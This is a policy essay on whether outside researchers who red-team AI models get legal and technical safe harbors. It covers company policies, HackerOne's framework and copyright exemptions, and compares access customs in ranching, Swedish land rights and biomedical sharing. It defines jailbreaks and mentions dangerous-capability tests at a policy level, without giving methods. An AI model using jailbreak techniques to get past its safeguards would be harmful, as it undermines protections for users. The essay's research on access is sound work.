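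The Librarian of Congress granted a broad copyright exemption for security research in 2015 and widened it in 2018 and 2021, but each exemption lapses after three years unless someone gets it renewed. In 2026, Blaze and Bellovin asked for another renewal in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. Renewal looks likely because the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The renewed exemptions would last until October 2030.

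None of these measures required a private company to tolerate testing. The government withdrew some of its threats and set an example with its own agencies, while companies adopted the practice because it benefited them. This is encouraging evidence for those who hope access to AI can rest on norms, though it concerns permission to test, not a right to be given access.

### What AI companies offered in 2024

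Longpre and 22 colleagues tried to bring the same custom to AI. They compared the published policies of seven companies in early 2024 and drew on their experience of *red teaming*, attacking a system to find its flaws before someone malicious does. The table lists the main protections they recorded.

| Company and system | Bug bounty | Legal safe harbor | Reasons given for enforcement | Appeals process |
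|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Security; some academic safety research from January 2024 | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | None | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Security only, at Anthropic's sole discretion | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | None | Partly | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Yes | Security and privacy only, at Meta's sole discretion | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | None | No | Yes |
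| Cohere, Command | No | Stress tests allowed on conditions, without an explicit legal promise | No | No |

The safe harbors mostly covered traditional break-ins, such as getting into someone else's account. They left out much of what AI researchers spend their time on, including *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The usual terms of service prohibited jailbreaks outright. A researcher could ask for special permission, but some access programmes never told applicants they had been rejected. Longpre and colleagues asked OpenAI whether its usage policy had exceptions for research and got no reply.

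"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney as companies known to have suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, but it describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near-copies of existing work. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Each new account cost money, and the company gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses he had already used. It also added penalties to its terms, warning that if a user knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

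Fear held back some research that bans did not. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they picked milder topics, delayed projects until someone else had gone first, or shared results only with friends. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that less established researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test, a concern that a safe harbor can do little to address.

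It is hard to tell how common all this was, because the reports of fear came from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do the research anyway, which leaves out anyone the terms had deterred completely. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The realistic danger was losing an account. The closest thing to a lawsuit against AI researchers that Longpre and colleagues cite is OpenAI's argument, in its defense against a copyright suit, that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence.

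### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues therefore asked companies for two commitments. One, a *legal safe harbor*, follows the software model. A company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms of service that forbid it, make no copyright claim against researchers for circumventing digital locks, and speak up for them if somebody else sued. It would cover research on any flaw in a model's behaviour, whoever the researcher was. Researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid harming users and report what they found. But a company can't waive criminal law. Asking an image generator for illegal images may be a crime whatever the purpose, so only the government could protect someone who tests for that.

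Under the *technical safe harbor*, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake. Telling these researchers apart from people who mean harm is difficult. Universities and nonprofits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, or researchers could register in advance, giving their names, affiliations, topics and timetable. If the company's filters flagged an account, staff could check the registration before closing the account. A researcher who still lost the account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would answer within about 30 days.

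Registration would help a doctoral student more than it would help Southen. One proposed test is whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised research institution, and Southen, a freelance artist, would probably fail it.

The technical promise, to leave researchers' accounts open, is also weaker in law. A company can close an account without relying on any statute, so the promise doesn't give a researcher a legal defence in the way that authorising the research does. A researcher could try to sue for breach of the promise, but few would do so over a subscription.

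### How much has changed since?

The proposal had an effect before its publication. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and some academic safety research. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking other companies to do the same. Later in 2024, Anthropic started paying for new universal jailbreaks that could expose dangers in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

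Progress after that was modest. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere with some protection beyond security, but found that no major developer had comprehensive protections. The companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, explain the slow pace by reporting that several unnamed companies had indicated they wouldn't change until the government made them.

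In 2026 the largest companies still prefer testers they have chosen. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a network of outside red teamers that OpenAI selects and commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also takes applications for a separate programme on safety and misuse. The OpenAI bug bounty page invites anyone acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", which are software security terms.

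Anthropic last updated its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in February 2025. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability, and not to disclose it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

The gap in protection for safety research has narrowed at OpenAI and Anthropic but not closed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds non-retaliation terms, but American researchers have no equivalent.

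The most ambitious attempt at a common standard is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) launched on January 20. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against researchers, make limited exceptions to their terms of service and support researchers against claims by third parties. It covers work on safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as ordinary security flaws. These promises are close to the legal protection Longpre and colleagues wanted, but the announcement doesn't include the other protection they wanted, a guarantee that researchers keep their accounts.

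New HackerOne programmes get its older safe harbor, for ordinary security research, unless they opt out, but they get the AI version only if they opt in. A company that has opted in can't switch the protection off without going through HackerOne, which makes it harder to withdraw quietly. But the framework covers only companies that use HackerOne and choose to adopt it, so being a customer doesn't by itself commit Anthropic to the AI safe harbor.

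### The help that researchers didn't get from Washington

HackerOne built its safe harbor framework partly because the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy leaves AI researchers unsure whether it covers them. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, its wording may not cover a study of whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice, because such a study isn't a search for a security flaw. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported in 2024 that the department was updating separate guidance on disclosure programmes to account for AI. HackerOne had pressed the department to say how the charging policy applies to AI, and Cohen was still waiting for an answer when the safe harbor came out.

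Researchers had also sought a copyright exemption through Jonathan Weiss's 2024 petition. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records the support of the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers for a broad exemption covering good-faith research on trustworthiness in general. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre report that the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner endorsed the idea.

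The Copyright Office refused to exempt AI security research from section 1201 because the obstacles that researchers described came from accounts and terms of service. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the decision as a plain denial. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* was more positive, arguing that if common AI research techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201, researchers who use them don't need an exemption. That is some reassurance, but a court could disagree, and the decision doesn't protect researchers from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or from having their accounts closed.

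Petitions for new exemptions in the current round were due in August 2026, and the Office has sorted them into ten classes. The first comments are due on December 7 and the last in March 2027. Anyone who asks again for an AI exemption will have to show that a technical lock, and not the company's account rules, blocks the research, which will be hard to do for hosted models.

### Who decides what counts as good faith?

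Every safe harbor protects only research done in "good faith", and in 2024 both Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had met that condition. A company could therefore read an embarrassing report, conclude that its author had acted in bad faith, and withdraw the protection just when the researcher needed it. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that companies give up this power. Meta still had such a clause in 2025, according to Klyman, Longpre and colleagues.

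Small changes to a definition can have a similar effect. In its definition, the Justice Department asks researchers to avoid harm "to individuals or the public". IBM (2025) uses nearly the same sentence in its policy but adds harm to IBM. The company may well mean damage to its computers, but a nervous researcher with an unflattering result could think it includes damage to IBM's reputation.

HackerOne's guidance recommends that the company and the researcher decide together whether the work was in good faith, that they look to accepted practice if they can't agree, and that the company never remove protection retroactively. But it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if they still disagree. This matters less in software, because a company that mistreats an honest tester gets a bad reputation among testers whose help it needs. AI companies have less to fear from a reputation for treating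 bias researchers harshly.

### Where AI differs from software

The airline in the earlier example wants to know about its leaking tickets because it will lose customers over the leak. An AI company also wants to know if its model can be talked into helping with a biological weapon, and Anthropic pays for such reports. But evidence that a model discriminates or copies artists' work is mainly useful to people who might sue the company. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation. Protection has grown fastest where the company wants the results, so I expect bias researchers to be the last to get it.

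The 90-day wait also assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. An airline can correct its website, and then the student can publish. But a developer can train a model against one jailbreak and find that a reworded version still works. When the flaw is bias, people may not agree on what an unbiased answer would be. In such cases, it is unclear what the researcher is waiting for. Some attacks also work on several companies' models, but HackerOne's safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who wants to test an attack on five companies' models therefore needs permission from all five.

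Rules about minimal testing also suit AI research badly. One stranger's ticket is enough to prove that the airline has a problem, but bias is a pattern across many answers, so a single odd answer proves almost nothing. To find bias, a researcher may have to send thousands of nearly identical prompts, some of them offensive, which can look like abuse to an automated filter.

A test for dangerous capabilities can use the same prompt as an attempt at misuse. To check whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask it, and if the safeguards fail, the researcher receives the instructions. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue that safety testing adds no risk, since hostile governments will find the flaws anyway. This seems too strong, because other people might also use a published jailbreak, including some who couldn't have found it themselves. In their longer paper,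 Longpre and colleagues are more careful. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks but say the trade-off needs more evidence. Advance registration and confidential reporting would reduce the danger but not remove it.

Even a perfect safe harbor would not give researchers more access than they already had. HackerOne states that adopting one doesn't change a programme's scope. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download them and nobody could close their accounts. To study a hosted model properly, researchers often wanted the version from before safety training, the model's internal representations, or a copy that wouldn't change during the study.

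## When does a custom of access to private property hold without a statute?

Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and researchers testing models from ordinary accounts, depend on companies continuing to allow access that no law requires. Landowners have let neighbours and strangers onto their property on similar terms for centuries, and some of these customs have lasted much better than others. Most of the theory about why comes from two books. The law professor Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) is about cattle ranchers in California, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is about communities that share pastures, forests and irrigation water.

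### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Ellickson wanted to test a thought experiment by the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher's cattle eat a farmer's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would agree on the same fences and the same number of cattle, whichever of them the law favoured. Shasta County, in northern California, suited the test because its law varied from one area to the next. A rancher whose cattle wander onto unfenced land and do damage usually owes nothing on "open range" but has to pay on "closed range". The county's elected board had closed the range in dozens of places since 1945.

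In *Of Coase and Cattle*, an early version of part of the book, Ellickson (1986) found that the legal status of the land had no effect on how neighbours settled these disputes. They mostly ignored the law, since learning and enforcing their rights would have cost more than the grass was worth. Almost everybody thought that owners should keep their animals off other people's land, whatever kind of range it was, and that a good neighbour puts up with small losses. The custom was to telephone the owner, who would apologise and fetch the animal. Some ranchers spent up to $100 feeding a stray for months and never asked for the money. In most years, nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

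Neighbours could be relaxed because they kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom. They also dealt with each other over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and expected to go on doing so for years. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's cattle and turned down compensation, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

People who didn't control their animals first faced gossip. If that failed, a victim might drive the cattle somewhere very inconvenient or threaten to shoot them, and Ellickson learned of two people who had done so. Shooting the cattle was a crime, but people thought it fair after a warning.

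Gossip didn't work on a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He didn't care what nearby owners of small properties thought of him, so they complained to the county cattlemen's association, but he didn't care much about its opinion either. The association's president explained that Ellis hadn't been in the county very long, though he had lived there for ten years. One neighbour eventually sued Ellis and settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid. By then the neighbour was also campaigning to close the range that Ellis used.

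So the law was still in the background. Officials warned careless ranchers that the board might close the range, and ranchers who let their herds roam feared the board more than they feared law enforcement. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the 1991 book, points out that Ellickson himself allows for "feedback loops" between law and informal order. His study shows that people can settle everyday disputes without using the law, but not that their customs would survive if nobody could change the law.

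In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a history of similar disputes in lands that British emigrants settled, Karsten calls both Coase's and Ellickson's models flawed and notes that both assume people calculate their own advantage. The ranchers did tend to explain themselves in moral terms. One compared letting his cattle graze next door to sitting down uninvited to a dinner his neighbour's wife had cooked. The assumption probably fits companies better, because they answer to shareholders.

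### What lasting commons have in common

Ostrom studied resources such as fisheries and pastures, which are hard to fence off and where each person's use leaves less for others. Her long-lived examples included Swiss mountain meadows, Japanese village commons, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She identified eight broad features of the successful communities, which she called design principles, but found no specific rules that all of them shared.

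Several of Ostrom's eight principles bear on access to property. The first in the summary table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* is that everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. Others are that most people affected by the rules can help change them and that monitors check how users behave. Life Itself's *Elinor Ostrom's 8 Principles for Managing a Commons* adds penalties that start small and grow, and an inexpensive way to settle disputes. It also includes respect from outside authorities for the community's right to make its own rules, so even Ostrom's self-governing villages depended on the state not to interfere.

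According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, failed commons usually lack these features. This is decent evidence, but it comes from groups whose members shared a resource and needed one another's restraint. An outside researcher and an AI company are in a different position because only the company has a model to share.

Taken together, the two books suggest five conditions under which a custom of access can last without a court to enforce it:

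1. The same people deal with each other repeatedly, so bad behaviour today costs them something later.
2. Other people can see whether an owner has kept to the custom.
3. The people whom a breach harms can punish it cheaply.
4. Both sides gain from the custom over time.
5. The limits are clear enough for people to tell a breach from a legitimate refusal.

### What one refusal costs

A simple model from game theory, the study of strategic choices, puts most of these conditions into one formula. Suppose an owner gets an awkward request for access. Refusing brings an immediate gain, but if others notice, the owner loses a good reputation for ever. The custom holds if

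G ≤ p × B × d/(1 − d)

| Symbol | Meaning | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| G | What the owner gains by one refusal | Secrets kept, staff time saved, an embarrassing finding avoided |
| p | The probability that others notice the refusal | The chance that researchers, customers or lawmakers hear of it and think it unjustified |
| B | What good standing is worth in each period | Easier hiring, more trusting customers, less pressure for regulation |
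| d | How much the owner values a benefit one period from now, as a fraction of the same benefit today | How much the company cares about its reputation next year, compared with this year |

The right-hand side is the owner's expected loss. An owner in good standing gains B in each future period. Next period's B is worth B × d today, the following one B × d², and so on, for a total of B × d/(1 − d). The owner loses this total with probability p.

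If G = 50, B = 10 and d = 0.9, future good standing is worth 90 today, so the custom holds only if p is at least 50/90, or about 0.56. If d falls to 0.8, good standing is worth only 40, and the owner does better by refusing even when everybody is certain to notice. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how sensitive a custom is to the owner's patience.

The formula also ignores that people forgive. With d = 0.9 and certain detection, a bad reputation has to last at least eight periods for the owner to lose more than the 50 it gained. If punishing an owner is burdensome, people may not bother, so the owner keeps B despite the refusal. Vague limits lower p, because observers who hear of a refusal can't tell whether it broke the custom.

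### Walking in Sweden

Country walkers are a harder test of custom than ranchers, because many of them will never meet the landowner. Sweden nevertheless has a very broad custom of public access, *allemansrätten* ("everyone's right"). The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency publishes the standard short guide, *Allemansrätten*, by the retired Supreme Court judge Bengtsson (2023).

Walkers in Sweden may cross other people's land and stay there briefly without asking. Skiers and cyclists have nearly the same freedom, while horse riders have to be more careful and motorists have almost none. People may also pitch a tent for up to two nights if they don't bother the owner or damage nature, according to Naturkartan's *The Outdoor Access Rights (Allemansrätten)*, an outdoor guide. In return, visitors must follow the rule "don't disturb, don't destroy". They must keep away from homes, avoid significant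 harm to the land or the owner's livelihood, and be considerate of wildlife and other visitors.

No statute created Sweden's right of public access to nature, *allemansrätten*, or lists what it includes. It developed as a custom, though Bengtsson finds custom a poor guide to the details because it varies between regions and generations. Since 1994 the constitution has guaranteed everyone access to nature under *allemansrätten*, as an exception to its protection of property, but it doesn't define the term.

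Lawyers work out the limits of the right from the criminal code. It forbids people to leave the road and cross a plantation, the private plot around a house, or any other land that crossing could damage. The penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison. Another offence protects homes, gardens and yards. Roughly, the public may walk wherever these offences don't apply.

Even the private plot around a house has no fixed size. Where trees or rocks block the view, a walker may be able to pass within 10 or 15 metres of the house, while in the open 40 or 50 metres is usually enough. Courts rarely settle such questions, because few people think a case is worth the trouble and owners often don't know who the walker was.

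Sweden's custom survives without much repeated dealing partly because a single careful walker does the owner almost no harm. G is therefore close to zero, and even a small risk to the owner's reputation is enough to keep the custom going. Landowners also benefit from the right. Bengtsson notes that it matters almost as much to people with houses in the country as to city dwellers, because they too want to walk beyond their own boundaries.

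But Swedish authorities also enforce the custom against owners. A landowner needs the municipality's permission to put up a "Private" sign, except where the public clearly has no right to be. If a fence blocks land that matters for recreation, the county administrative board can order the owner to make a way through at public expense. The board can have the whole fence taken down if its only purpose is to keep people out.

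The boards weigh the owner's reasons. In 1961 Sweden's highest administrative court supported an opening in a fence around a bathing place, although the owner's cottage was only about 70 metres away. In 1991 the court refused an opening on a shore 150 metres from a manor house, where the land looked more like a private park.

*Allemansrätten* began as a custom and is now enforceable, but walkers have little power to enforce it themselves. Swedish law has traditionally given them no compensation for being kept out, so they rely on public authorities to act for them.

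### Norway and Scotland

Norway put much of a similar custom into its Outdoor Recreation Act of 1957. Anyone may walk on uncultivated land all year round, and on farmland in winter when the ground is frozen or under snow. The act also sets exact limits for some things that people in Sweden have to guess. Campers must stay at least 150 metres from an inhabited house, and they need the owner's permission to stay longer than two nights, except in the mountains and other remote places. Bengtsson thinks Norway's law is a good model, but he doesn't expect Sweden to copy it soon because the questions are complicated and politically controversial.

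Scotland's Land Reform Act of 2003 gives everyone a right to use most land and inland water, as long as they behave responsibly. The Scottish Outdoor Access Code explains what responsible behaviour means. For example, campers should come in small numbers and stay only two or three nights in one place. Ignoring the code isn't an offence in itself, but a court can consider it when deciding whether somebody behaved responsibly. Local authorities have a duty to defend access, and owners may not put up signs or fences mainly to keep people out.

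Scotland's combination of a statute and a code is attractive. Under the statute, walkers don't need an owner's permission, and an owner who wants to exclude them has to show that the land, or their conduct, falls outside the right of access. The code handles details that would be awkward to write into law. AI researchers might want a similar default of access.

### Dartmoor and the limits of English custom

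England has opened much less land to the public than Scotland has, and mostly by statute. *Big Issue*, a British magazine, reported that 8 per cent of England is open to the public, while in Scotland the public can use most of the land. According to the government's guide *Use your right to roam*, people may walk, run, climb and watch wildlife on open mountain, moor, heath, down and common land, but they usually may not camp, cycle or ride a horse there.

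Dartmoor, a national park in south-west England, is an exception. Backpackers had long camped on its commons, private moorland where other local people may graze animals. Alexander and Diana Darwall have owned an estate there since 2013. When the park authority proposed new byelaws in 2021, the Darwalls' solicitors objected that the public had no right to camp without the landowner's permission. The couple sued the authority in 2022, saying they were worried about harm from campers.

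The landowners won at first. The authority had argued in writing that camping was a local custom, but its lawyer hardly pressed the point in court and relied more on a settled practice since the Dartmoor Commons Act of 1985, which gave the public access to the commons. Flaux (2023), in *Darwall v DNPA*, rejected both arguments. Before 1985 the public had no legal right even to walk on most of the commons, so in his view anyone who camped there needed the owner's consent, and a custom that depends on consent has no legal force.

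One witness, who had camped on Dartmoor both before and after 1985, recalled that a landowner had challenged him in 1986 or 1987 and that he had moved on. Flaux found it striking that the man hadn't insisted on his right to stay, so his moving on counted against the custom in court, even though such courtesy helps customs survive.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision later in 2023, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the campers too. The Supreme Court based its ruling on the 1985 act, not on custom. The act gives the public access "for the purpose of open-air recreation", and Sales and Stephens (2025), in *Darwall and another v Dartmoor National Park Authority*, held that camping is open-air recreation in the ordinary sense of the words. They also held that public byelaws should set the limits on access, and that owners shouldn't add their own restrictions by suing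 visitors for trespass.

The Darwalls had appealed to the principle that courts shouldn't read a statute as overriding basic rights, including property rights, unless it does so clearly. The judges thought this act was clear. Layard (2025), in *Darwall and the Public Life of Private Property*, notes that few people had expected a dispute about camping to raise constitutional questions. The campers won because of one sentence in an act Parliament had passed forty years earlier, and the custom probably wouldn't have held without it.

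Few other places have such a sentence. The Open Spaces Society, which campaigns for public access and supported the authority in court, counts Dartmoor among a handful of places in England where backpackers may camp without permission (*Dartmoor camping*). The government has promised a consultation paper on access to nature "during this Parliament", a phrase that one member of the House of Lords called meaningless in June 2026 (Hansard, *Access to Nature Green Paper*, 2026). On December 1, a year after the government published its plan for better access, the society was still asking what the government had done (Bruce, *Where is the new Public Access?*, 2026).

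### Crowds, businesses and fences

Even well-established rights of access can be disputed in some situations, such as commercial use. A Swedish company rented out rafting equipment and sent its customers to one stretch of rapids, where they wore down the bank. The landowner went to court and got the rafting stopped, although nobody had committed a crime. The Supreme Court decided in 1996 that businesses may use *allemansrätten*, but not so intensively that they cause the owner real damage or inconvenience.

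Crowding causes a similar problem even when nobody makes money. If forty botanists cross a meadow in single file, each does no noticeable harm, but together they leave a path. Bengtsson explains that Swedish courts probably couldn't punish any one of them, though the organiser might have to pay for the damage. In Scotland, heavy use of the shores of Loch Lomond led the national park to introduce byelaws. The right to camp survived, but since 2017 people have needed a permit or a campsite in the most popular places during the busy season, which lasts much of the year.

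Some owners try to shrink the area open to the public. Bengtsson describes Swedes who put flower beds, terraces and fixed seats around a popular bathing place so that it starts to look like part of a garden. Rules against building near the shore, usually within 100 metres of the water, are meant to prevent this. Several parties in parliament want to weaken those rules in favour of landowners.

People also disagree about what is reasonable. Scotland's act excludes from its right of access enough land around a house to give the occupants reasonable privacy, and it lets local judges decide how much is enough. In 2007 a judge let the businesswoman Ann Gloag keep walkers out of the fenced grounds around her castle near Perth. A year later, another judge let the owners of an estate near Stirling close only part of theirs. The act didn't end disagreement about what is reasonable, but it let people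 take their disputes to court.

### From moorland to models

Applying the work of Ellickson, Ostrom and Bengtsson to AI companies is a rough analogy, since none of them made claims about AI. It fits best for researchers who test models from ordinary accounts. Like walkers, they use something that is already open to other people, and each of them puts little burden on the owner. The company can respect the custom by not interfering with their accounts.

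The custom's weak points also carry over to AI access. A rival that copies a model's answers under cover of research is a bit like the rafting company, and thousands of automated queries can degrade a service much as heavy foot traffic damages a meadow. Under Swedish law, the harm visitors do generally matters more in such cases than their reasons for coming. A similar rule might serve AI researchers better than a "good faith" test applied by the company itself, at least where the danger comes from the volume of testing. It would work less well for dangerous-capability tests, where a single successful query can do harm.

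Evaluators who work inside a company want something closer to entering a house, which *allemansrätten*, Sweden's right of public access to the countryside, has never covered. Their access differs from a country walk in four ways that make a custom harder to maintain.

Providing access costs the owner something every time, because evaluators need secure machines, computing power and hours of staff time. The formula above covers a one-off temptation to refuse, but a company can also save money by ending access altogether. If access costs c in every period, and everyone would notice its end, the company gains by continuing only if c is no more than d × B. With the same numbers as before, the limit is 9. A company that would resist a one-off temptation worth 50 might therefore still drop a programme that costs 10 a year. Outside funding for evaluators would help, but it can't replace the time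 engineers spend answering their questions.

Access to a company's internal systems also needs the owner's active help. A Swedish landowner keeps to the custom by doing nothing, and usually has to do something visible, such as building a fence, to break it. An AI company can break the custom quietly, by not answering an email, taking six weeks to issue a login, or handing over technically complete but useless documents. This makes p much lower than it is for a landowner. Transluce has the right to publish what OpenAI declined to show it, which is useful because it makes a quiet refusal visible.

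Enforcement is harder too. A county board can order a gap in a fence and check that it is there, but checking whether an engineer has explained a dataset properly is much harder. There is also no standard amount of access to insist on. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that the access researchers need depends on their question.

The most serious difference between walkers and evaluators is that an evaluator may find something wrong. Walkers don't inspect the landowner's accounts, so an owner who is hiding something has no more reason to keep them out than any other owner. For an AI company, G depends on what there is to find. Suppose again that B is 10 and d is 0.9. If a routine visit would cost the company 5, the custom holds as long as p is at least 0.06. If an investigation after an accident would cost it 100, no value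 of p is high enough. A custom could therefore hold through years of routine visits and then fail when an accident needs to be investigated.

If companies with nothing to hide always let evaluators in, people will assume the worst about a company that refuses, so refusing hurts the company. But this works only if a refusal has no innocent explanation, and an AI company can almost always point to trade secrets, privacy or security. The fewer of these excuses the industry accepts, the more strongly a refusal suggests that the company has something to hide.

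Competition makes things worse by lowering d. A company that expects the next two years to decide which developers survive has little reason to protect its reputation in year five. New management can have the same effect. Neighbours in Shasta County could not shame Ellis, who had arrived too recently to care, and a new chief executive of an AI company could be just as indifferent to a predecessor's promise.

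Other features of the AI industry are more favourable to a custom of access. A few companies deal with a few evaluators repeatedly, and their staff often know each other, so news of bad behaviour spreads quickly. Companies may also share an interest in the custom because they want their rivals to admit inspectors, as Amodei assumed in his September pledge. Lawmakers can make companies more careful without passing a law, just as the Shasta County board's power to change the rules made ranchers more careful even when the board didn't use it.

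But close relationships can lead an evaluator to overlook a small fault to stay on good terms with an AI company, which puts other people's safety at risk. Ellickson's ranchers also overlooked small losses to stay on good terms, but this was generous of them because the grass was theirs.

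## How well have sharing norms worked for scientists who need proprietary materials and data?

Scientists often need things that others own, such as a patented technique, a cell line or another team's data. Usually no law entitles them to these things, so they depend on the owner's goodwill, as evaluators of AI systems do. Nobody has yet counted AI companies' refusals because their agreements with evaluators are too new, but several teams have counted refusals in older fields.

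### Patented tools that scientists use without asking

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or using an invention, even for research. Many American scientists believed that a "research exemption" protected their non-commercial work, but in 2002 an appeals court made clear that the exemption covers little.

The physicist John Madey moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke University in 1989, and he personally owned two patents on equipment in it. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997, and he resigned the next year. Duke kept using the equipment, so Madey sued. The trial judge sided with Duke because its research was academic and not for profit.

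The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, disagreed in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). It confined the exemption to work done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". A university's research fails this test even if it has no commercial use, because it is part of the university's business of educating students and attracting grants and staff. The court sent the case back to the trial judge, so it didn't settle whether Duke had some other defence.

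Almost any university laboratory that used a patented method without a licence was, then, technically breaking the law. In *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research*, Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) studied what scientists did in practice. In autumn 2004 they sent a questionnaire to 1,125 biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals, nonprofit institutes and government laboratories, and 414 replied. Only 1% reported that a patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none reported abandoning a project because of one.

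The main reason was that scientists generally ignored patents. Only 5% regularly checked whether what they were using was patented. While 22% said their institution had sent them a notice about respecting patents, the notice made no difference to whether they checked.

"Tolerance" is a slightly generous word for this, since patent owners often didn't know about the infringement. They also had little reason to look for it, because a university laboratory rarely reduces their sales. They have been stricter with clinical laboratories that charge for diagnostic tests. Madey was unusual because he knew exactly which machines Duke was running and had fallen out with the people running them.

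### Materials that somebody has to send

Walsh and colleagues also asked about physical materials and other research inputs, such as genes, proteins, drugs and software. Biomedical scientists have a well-established norm that anyone who publishes a result should share the materials behind it, and the US National Institutes of Health has issued guidelines to encourage this.

Three quarters of the academics had asked for such an input in the previous two years, and 19% said they never received the last one they asked for. Over the same period, 14% had abandoned at least one project because another academic didn't supply what they needed. That is about 7% a year, compared with none who abandoned a project because of a patent.

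People who received requests estimated that they had turned down about 7% of them, while people who made requests put the figure at 18%. Perhaps requesters count a request that goes unanswered for months as a refusal, and recipients do not.

Sharing may also have been getting worse. An earlier survey found that genomics scientists refused about 10% of requests in the late 1990s, and Walsh and colleagues found that they refused 18% in 2003 and 2004. The earlier survey asked only about materials behind published work, but Walsh's team telephoned people whose requests had failed and found that this difference in scope didn't explain the rise.

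Scientists who refused to share material mostly cited the time and cost of preparing it, or competition from other laboratories. The statistics broadly support these explanations, but also link refusal to commercial activity, which few academics gave as a reason. Patents on the material made no significant difference. Scientists with more publications refused more often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern for reputation keeps people sharing. They may have received more requests than they could handle, or felt secure enough to ignore them.

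Companies were harder to deal with than universities. They wanted a signed contract for 70% of academics' requests, while academic suppliers wanted one for 35%. The initial terms of 58% of the company contracts restricted publication. Some restrictions only gave the supplier time to file a patent, but others could have let it suppress an unfavorable result, and the survey couldn't distinguish between the two kinds.

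Contracts didn't make refusal more likely, though. Suppliers who asked for one ended up refusing 12% of requests, and those who didn't ask refused 23%. This counts against the idea that formal terms spoil a relationship that would have worked on trust. It doesn't prove that contracts help, because a supplier who sends one is at least considering the request.

Research can go ahead without any action from a patent owner, but it stops if the only laboratory with a cell line doesn't supply it. The good record with patents is therefore some evidence of how norms would work for researchers who test an AI model from an ordinary account, but very little evidence of how they would work for evaluators who need a company to hand over internal records.

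### Seed that farmers could plant and scientists couldn't study

By 2008 more than half of the corn planted in the United States carried a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant toxic to certain insects. Scientists at public universities had always bought new farm products from shops, tested them and told farmers what they found, but they couldn't legally do this with genetically modified seed.

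Buyers of seed from Monsanto, Pioneer and Syngenta had to accept an agreement set out on a tag on the bag. Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* reports that for a decade these agreements had forbidden all independent research, including comparisons with other companies' seed. An AI company's terms of service can prohibit research in much the same way.

Scientists could ask seed companies for permission, but *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues, 2010) reports that universities had to negotiate it again for each project. A company could end a study partway through or prevent publication. To compare several companies' products, a scientist needed a separate agreement with each company, and any of them could pull out if its seed was doing badly. Scientists couldn't easily follow up a surprising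 result, because the new experiment needed new permission.

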